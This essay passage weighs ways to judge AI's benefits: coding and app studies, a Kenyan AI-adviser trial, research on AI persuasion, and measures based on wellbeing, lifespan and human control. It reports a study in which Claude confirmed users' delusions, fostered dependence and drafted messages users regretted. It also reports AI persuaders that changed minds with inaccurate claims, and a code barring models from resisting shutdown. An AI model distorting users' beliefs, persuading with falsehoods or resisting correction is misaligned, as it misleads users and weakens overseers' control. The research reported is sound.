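Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four.

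The likely reason for the gap between code and releases is that people still do some of the steps, such as reviewing the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose a release depends equally on the amount of code, x, and the human effort that goes into it, h. With that elasticity, output is (½x<sup>−3</sup> + ½h<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>. If x and h both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. (Their own model has several such steps in a row.)

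How much power the tools gave these developers depends on what they wanted. They could finish about 30 per cent more programs, but those who wanted an audience had to compete for it with every other developer. Suppose 100 new apps used to attract 10,000 users between them, and AI raises the number of apps to 130 without attracting anyone new. The average number of users per app then falls from 100 to about 77.

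A volunteer who builds a rota app for her twelve-person choir gets exactly what she wanted, but her app would look like a failure in the marketplace figures. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience, but they can't tell whether those apps are bad or just undiscovered so far. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. The flat usage figures therefore suggest that AI hasn't given developers more influence over the public, but they don't rule out that it has helped developers in other ways.

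The comparison also isn't randomised, so some of the extra code might have appeared anyway, for example if a programmer started using an agent because she was about to begin a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

### Who gains

An average can hide some people's losses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a randomised trial with small-business owners in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The trial had 640 participants, in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half the participants could consult a business adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp.

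In the published version of the paper, Otis and colleagues could not rule out that the adviser had no effect on average. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15 per cent, while those with weaker businesses did about 8 per cent worse. Suppose a strong business earned $200 a week and a weak one $100. After these changes, they would earn about $230 and $92, so the strong business would go from earning twice as much as the weak one to two and a half times as much.

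The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. All the owners with the adviser had the same access, yet some seem to have ended up worse off, which is strong evidence against judging individual power by access alone.

However, the Kenyan trial used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, and 80 per cent of the participants had never used generative AI before. A better adviser might notice that an owner can't afford a suggestion, or talk her out of a bad one. Demirer and colleagues also found contrary evidence in programming, where the effects were larger among less active developers. This doesn't show that AI now helps the least skilled people most, because a developer who rarely posts code may be an expert who spends most of the week in meetings. Repeating the Kenyan trial with a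 current model would be much more informative.

Use of AI also differs between countries, though the gap among programmers seems to be closing. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States. They called the American lead over other countries modest and shrinking.

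They also estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent. If all the AI-written functions had been extra work, output would have risen by about 41 per cent (1/0.71). The comparison is rough because the two figures use different units, but most of those functions probably replaced ones that people would have written themselves. A country's share of AI-written code is therefore a much better measure of how its programmers work than of how much more they can do.

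Programmers are also a poor guide to how income affects access, because they already have computers, training and a decent internet connection. Language can be a barrier too. In its reply to Zuckerberg, the Lowy Institute warns that an AI system can be available everywhere and still reflect the languages and assumptions of the countries it comes from. It points to SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore designed around Southeast Asian languages, as an alternative.

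The reply also mentions that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a way to give everyone tools and information. According to the reply, the main beneficiary was Facebook, which gained new markets.

### Handing decisions to Claude

An agent can help people get more done while weakening their control over what they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values.

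Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead her into thinking the forest is worthless scrub. It could leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, though she doesn't really rank them that way. Or, with her facts and values intact, she could ask the system to write her comment to the planners because she is short of time, and submit something that doesn't reflect her position.

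Researchers usually can't tell from a single conversation whether any of this happened, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for it. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases in its account of the research.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
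| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote full romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

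We can't tell from these rates how many people are at risk. If severe belief distortion were spread evenly, someone who had two conversations a day would experience it about once every 650 days. If it were concentrated among people in a crisis, most users would never experience it, while a few might experience it every day. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. They did find higher rates when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it.

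A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users had adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. In about 1 in 5,600, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

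Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got above-average ratings. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. Users who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to complain about it. Similarly, the people with weaker bargaining agents in Anthropic's market didn't notice that they got worse deals.

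High ratings might also mean that people like to defer to someone else, which isn't always bad for them. But a company that trained its models directly on these ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

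Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the company's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing unflattering results, but readers can't check the private conversations behind them. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since two people picking levels at random would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time.

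Small labelling errors can greatly distort the count of something rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations out of 1.5 million. If Claude wrongly labelled 1 in every 2,000 conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,150 would be mistakes. The first filter also made errors in the other direction, discarding roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have counted. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

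Even rough rates are useful, because they describe a loss that Heitzig and Potham's measure can miss. The formula ignores which goals a person has, so if an agent talked someone into wanting a different career but left her equally able to pursue either one, her score would stay the same. False beliefs could still lower her score by making her worse at reaching her goals.

### Changing people's minds

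An AI system can also give its operator power over other people by persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the study.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat, and rated it again. Participants were randomly assigned to chat with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, or to chat about something unrelated. The AI persuaders shifted ratings by about 13 or 14 points more than the unrelated chat did.

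| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people from an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results then improved by only a point, which could easily be due to chance.

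The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Persuasion may therefore help people get what they want when it teaches them facts they didn't know, but people who change their minds because of false claims may be worse off and feel just as well informed.

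The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore gives an operator little lasting power over opinions, but a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election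 doesn't need the effect to last.

The experiments show that AI caused the changes, because the researchers assigned conversation partners at random. They don't show how AI would compare with a friend, doctor or politician whom the listener already trusts, or how it would do in a face-to-face conversation. The participants were also paid, and the median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a stranger's political message.

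Goertzel's company-town objection also applies to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in a contest can use the best AI persuader, the company that built it could influence the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. A personal agent might offer some protection by checking claims or condensing many messages into a few sentences. These experiments didn't test that, but it seems promising given how much AI's advantage shrank when it had to be brief.

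### Output, use and satisfaction

Companies can easily measure how much people produce with an agent, how often they use it and how highly they rate it. All of these can rise while people's power stays the same or falls. The coding figures show this for output, and the Claude ratings show it for satisfaction.

Frequent use of AI may not show that people gain from it, even though people rarely keep using a tool that does nothing for them. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR began a new experiment that August with newer tools, and a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

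METR now considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40 per cent of their time and the other half none, for an average saving of 20 per cent. If half of those who benefit refuse to take part, the average in the trial falls to about 13 per cent.

The developers who refused may have been right that AI now makes them much faster. They may also have found the work more pleasant with it, or lost the habit of working without it. Usage figures, including surveys of how many firms have adopted AI, look the same in all three cases. The three cases are very different under the individual-power standard, because someone who can no longer work without an agent has given its supplier power over her.

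A randomised trial can separate some of these explanations, but it can overstate the benefit of an agent when people compete for the same jobs or customers. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and researchers give an agent to half of the applicants. Thirty people with an agent get a job and 20 without one do, so the agent seems to raise a person's chances from 40 to 60 per cent. If everyone had an agent, there would still be only 50 jobs, so each person's chance would be 50 per cent. Some of the extra customers at a successful Kenyan food stall may likewise have come from the stall next door. Researchers could detect this by giving agents to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then comparing the towns.

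A trial could measure power more directly by asking people what they wanted to achieve in the next year and giving some of them agents. After a year, researchers would compare how many goals each group had reached, and check whether people who had changed their goals were still glad of the change some months later. They could then take the agents away for a month. If people kept most of their new abilities, the power would be largely their own. If they could do less than before the trial, the agents would have made them more capable only while the supplier let them use the agents.

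## Other measures of success: wellbeing, years of life and human control

An agent could help people reach more of their goals without making them happier, healthier or safer. Zuckerberg's individual-power standard would count that as success, but other standards might not. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to judge superintelligence by human wellbeing. Bostrom has calculated how it could affect how long people live, and MacAskill asks whether society could still change course afterwards.

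### Happier, healthier lives

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, writes that technology should help everyone live "happier, healthier lives", and that people should reject any technology that doesn't. His "humanist superintelligence" would serve people, stay under their control and mostly work in particular domains, such as medicine. He puts avoiding harm ahead of speed because he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control.

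One of Suleyman's examples is a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic puzzles, while doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. These scores measure diagnosis rather than wellbeing, since a correct diagnosis improves a patient's life only if it leads to better care. Suleyman doesn't say how he would measure wellbeing, but researchers have several methods.

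Survey researchers often ask people to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say where they stand. In other surveys, they ask how happy or anxious people felt yesterday, or whether the things they do seem worthwhile. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The parents of a newborn, for example, may be anxious and exhausted, yet feel that what they are doing is more worthwhile than ever.

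Some economists use a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values it at about £13,000. An AI companion that raised the satisfaction of a million people by 0.2 points for a year would produce 200,000 WELLBYs. A treatment that raised the satisfaction of 50,000 seriously ill people by four points for a year would produce the same number, though many people would think the treatment mattered more.

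### Content but dependent

People can also be satisfied with a life over which they have little control. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Amartya Sen warned that people who have lived with deprivation may lower their expectations and report that they are content. This is one reason he preferred to judge wellbeing by what people are able to do.

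Part of this problem is timing. Suppose a personal agent raises its users' life satisfaction from 6 to 8, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the company withdraws it for good. If that happens, their satisfaction falls to 4, because they have lost the skills and friendships they used to rely on. A survey taken this year would show a gain of two points. After 20 years, there is only a 36 per cent chance that the agent is still running, and the users' expected satisfaction is about 5.4, below the original 6.

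Researchers could deal with this by forecasting wellbeing as well as measuring it today. But that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks dependence is bad even if the company never withdraws the agent. People already depend on surgeons and waterworks without feeling diminished, though, so the objection is stronger when people rely on the agent to decide how to live than when they rely on it for services.

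Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct under which its models should discourage excessive reliance and emotional attachment, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One test scenario checks whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. At the time of the report, the company had not yet used the code to train its models. Microsoft acknowledges that it is still unclear how best to measure human wellbeing.

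### Counting years of life

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths, including deaths from ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

In his simplest case, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and the average rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of disaster, launching it raises life expectancy when

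(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

This calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 97 per cent of people. If three of every 100 people survived and had 1,400 years each, they would have 4,200 years between them, slightly more than the 4,000 years that all 100 would have had otherwise. Bostrom doesn't present the limit as an acceptable risk. He then considers versions in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and worse-off people count for more.

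He also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay lowers survival by only 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and at about 19 per cent the gain no longer exceeds the loss from delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore gives a best delay of 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, but only about eight months from 20 per cent.

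The second figure depends heavily on the death rate the model assumes. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which gives the right average remaining life of 40 years. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With 0.8 per cent in the same formula, the best delay starting from a 20 per cent risk is about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

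In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the first AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system. In many such cases, Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

### Who the count leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and sets aside the possibility that some digital minds might matter morally. Including future people could reverse his result. At roughly 130 million births a year, 100 billion people will be born in the next 770 years if humanity survives. Each percentage point of extinction risk then means losing a billion of those lives in expectation, while a one-year delay means losing at most 62 million lives. If we gave future lives equal weight, a one-year delay would be worth it even if it cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Some philosophers reject this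 reasoning because they think nobody is harmed by never being born.

People alive now also differ in their interests. In the model, superintelligence would lower death rates to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so someone who is already that young and healthy loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year would do best to accept a launch once the risk fell to about 48 per cent. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier date, other things being equal, although many of them may care more about their grandchildren's chances than their own.

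In the LessWrong discussion of *optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it to argue for faster AI development. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse this way of counting, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

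### Keeping the ability to change course

A society unsure what a good future looks like might avoid committing itself too early. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill notes that earlier generations were often confident about the perfect society and badly wrong. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", which he defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

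MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The society should also keep many futures possible and make decisions based on the better arguments. By this standard, superintelligence is a success if people can still notice and correct their mistakes.

That requires control over the machines. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft's code forbids models to resist correction or shutdown, and requires them to abandon a task if they can't complete it without breaking a rule. But the code puts Microsoft's absolute constraints first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, and then the user's preferences. A model could obey all of this and still leave the public with no influence over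 it. For MacAskill's purpose, people also need a way to overrule whoever gives the machines orders. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he favoured having a coalition of democracies, rather than any single actor, build superintelligence.

A government could test some aspects of human control. It could switch off, for a day, the AI system that schedules a hospital's operations and see whether the staff can cope, or estimate how long it would take to replace the supplier. It could also list the decisions that a future parliament would be unable to reverse. Counting the options that remain open wouldn't be enough, because closing some of them is an achievement. For example, the eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and hardly anyone wants to reverse it.

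The main objection to caution is that people would die waiting for new cures. If a slower path delayed those cures by five years, and they would have prevented half of all deaths, about 155 million people would die who could have lived. MacAskill recognises the conflict between curing diseases quickly and taking time to become wiser and safer, but his essay doesn't resolve it.

Caution can also entrench the people who enforce it. Bostrom warns that stopping AI development might require a powerful control apparatus, that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. The decision might always rest with people who can wait because they are neither old nor sick. He thinks the danger is smaller when a leading company uses its head start for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

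MacAskill's standard can partly accommodate this worry. A pause that nobody could lift would also be a failure, because people would have lost the ability to change course. A legislature could reduce this danger by making any pause expire after two years unless it voted for a new one, though that wouldn't help people who died in the meantime.

### Three invented outcomes

The measures can disagree even when everyone agrees on the facts. Take three imaginary outcomes:

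- **Agents:** Everyone has an excellent personal agent, but one company can switch them all off. People rate their lives 8 out of 10 and live another 50 years on average.
- **Long lives:** People live another 200 healthy years and rate their lives 7.5, but a council that nobody can remove decides public affairs.
- **Slow progress:** Elected governments and independent courts oversee AI and can change course. Medicine improves slowly, and people rate their lives 7 and live another 45 years.

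| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Long lives | Agents | Slow progress | Satisfaction adds up over a lifetime |
| Years of life | Long lives | Agents | Slow progress | The risk of catastrophe is the same in each |
| Human control | Slow progress | Agents | Long lives | The government can regulate the company |
| Individual power | Agents | Slow progress | Long lives | Power counts even if someone can take it away |

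Measuring wellbeing as satisfaction multiplied by years gives Long lives 1,500 points, Agents 400 and Slow progress 315. If we used average satisfaction per year instead, Agents would come first, because its score of 8 is higher than the next highest, 7.5.

The ranking by years of life is sensitive to risk only between Agents and Slow progress. If Agents carried an extra 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at the start, its expected 50 years would fall to 45, level with Slow progress. Long lives would keep its lead unless its extra risk reached 75 per cent.

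Agents ranks in the middle on human control only if a government could stop the company from misusing its switch. If the law could not restrain the company, Agents might rank no higher than Long lives. Slow progress could also lose first place if the officials who oversee AI stopped being accountable.

The ranking by individual power depends on what kind of power matters. Someone who thinks users don't really own power that a company can withdraw would put Slow progress first. Someone who counts only private goals, such as learning languages or raising a family, might move Long lives up, because 200 years leaves time for many of them.

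We could combine the measures by putting safety first, as Suleyman does. We would reject any outcome that people couldn't correct, then choose whichever of the rest gives the most wellbeing. This rule rejects Long lives, even though that outcome ranks first on two of the four measures. It selects Agents if the government can regulate the company and Slow progress if the government can't. A patient with a year to live could reasonably object to either choice.
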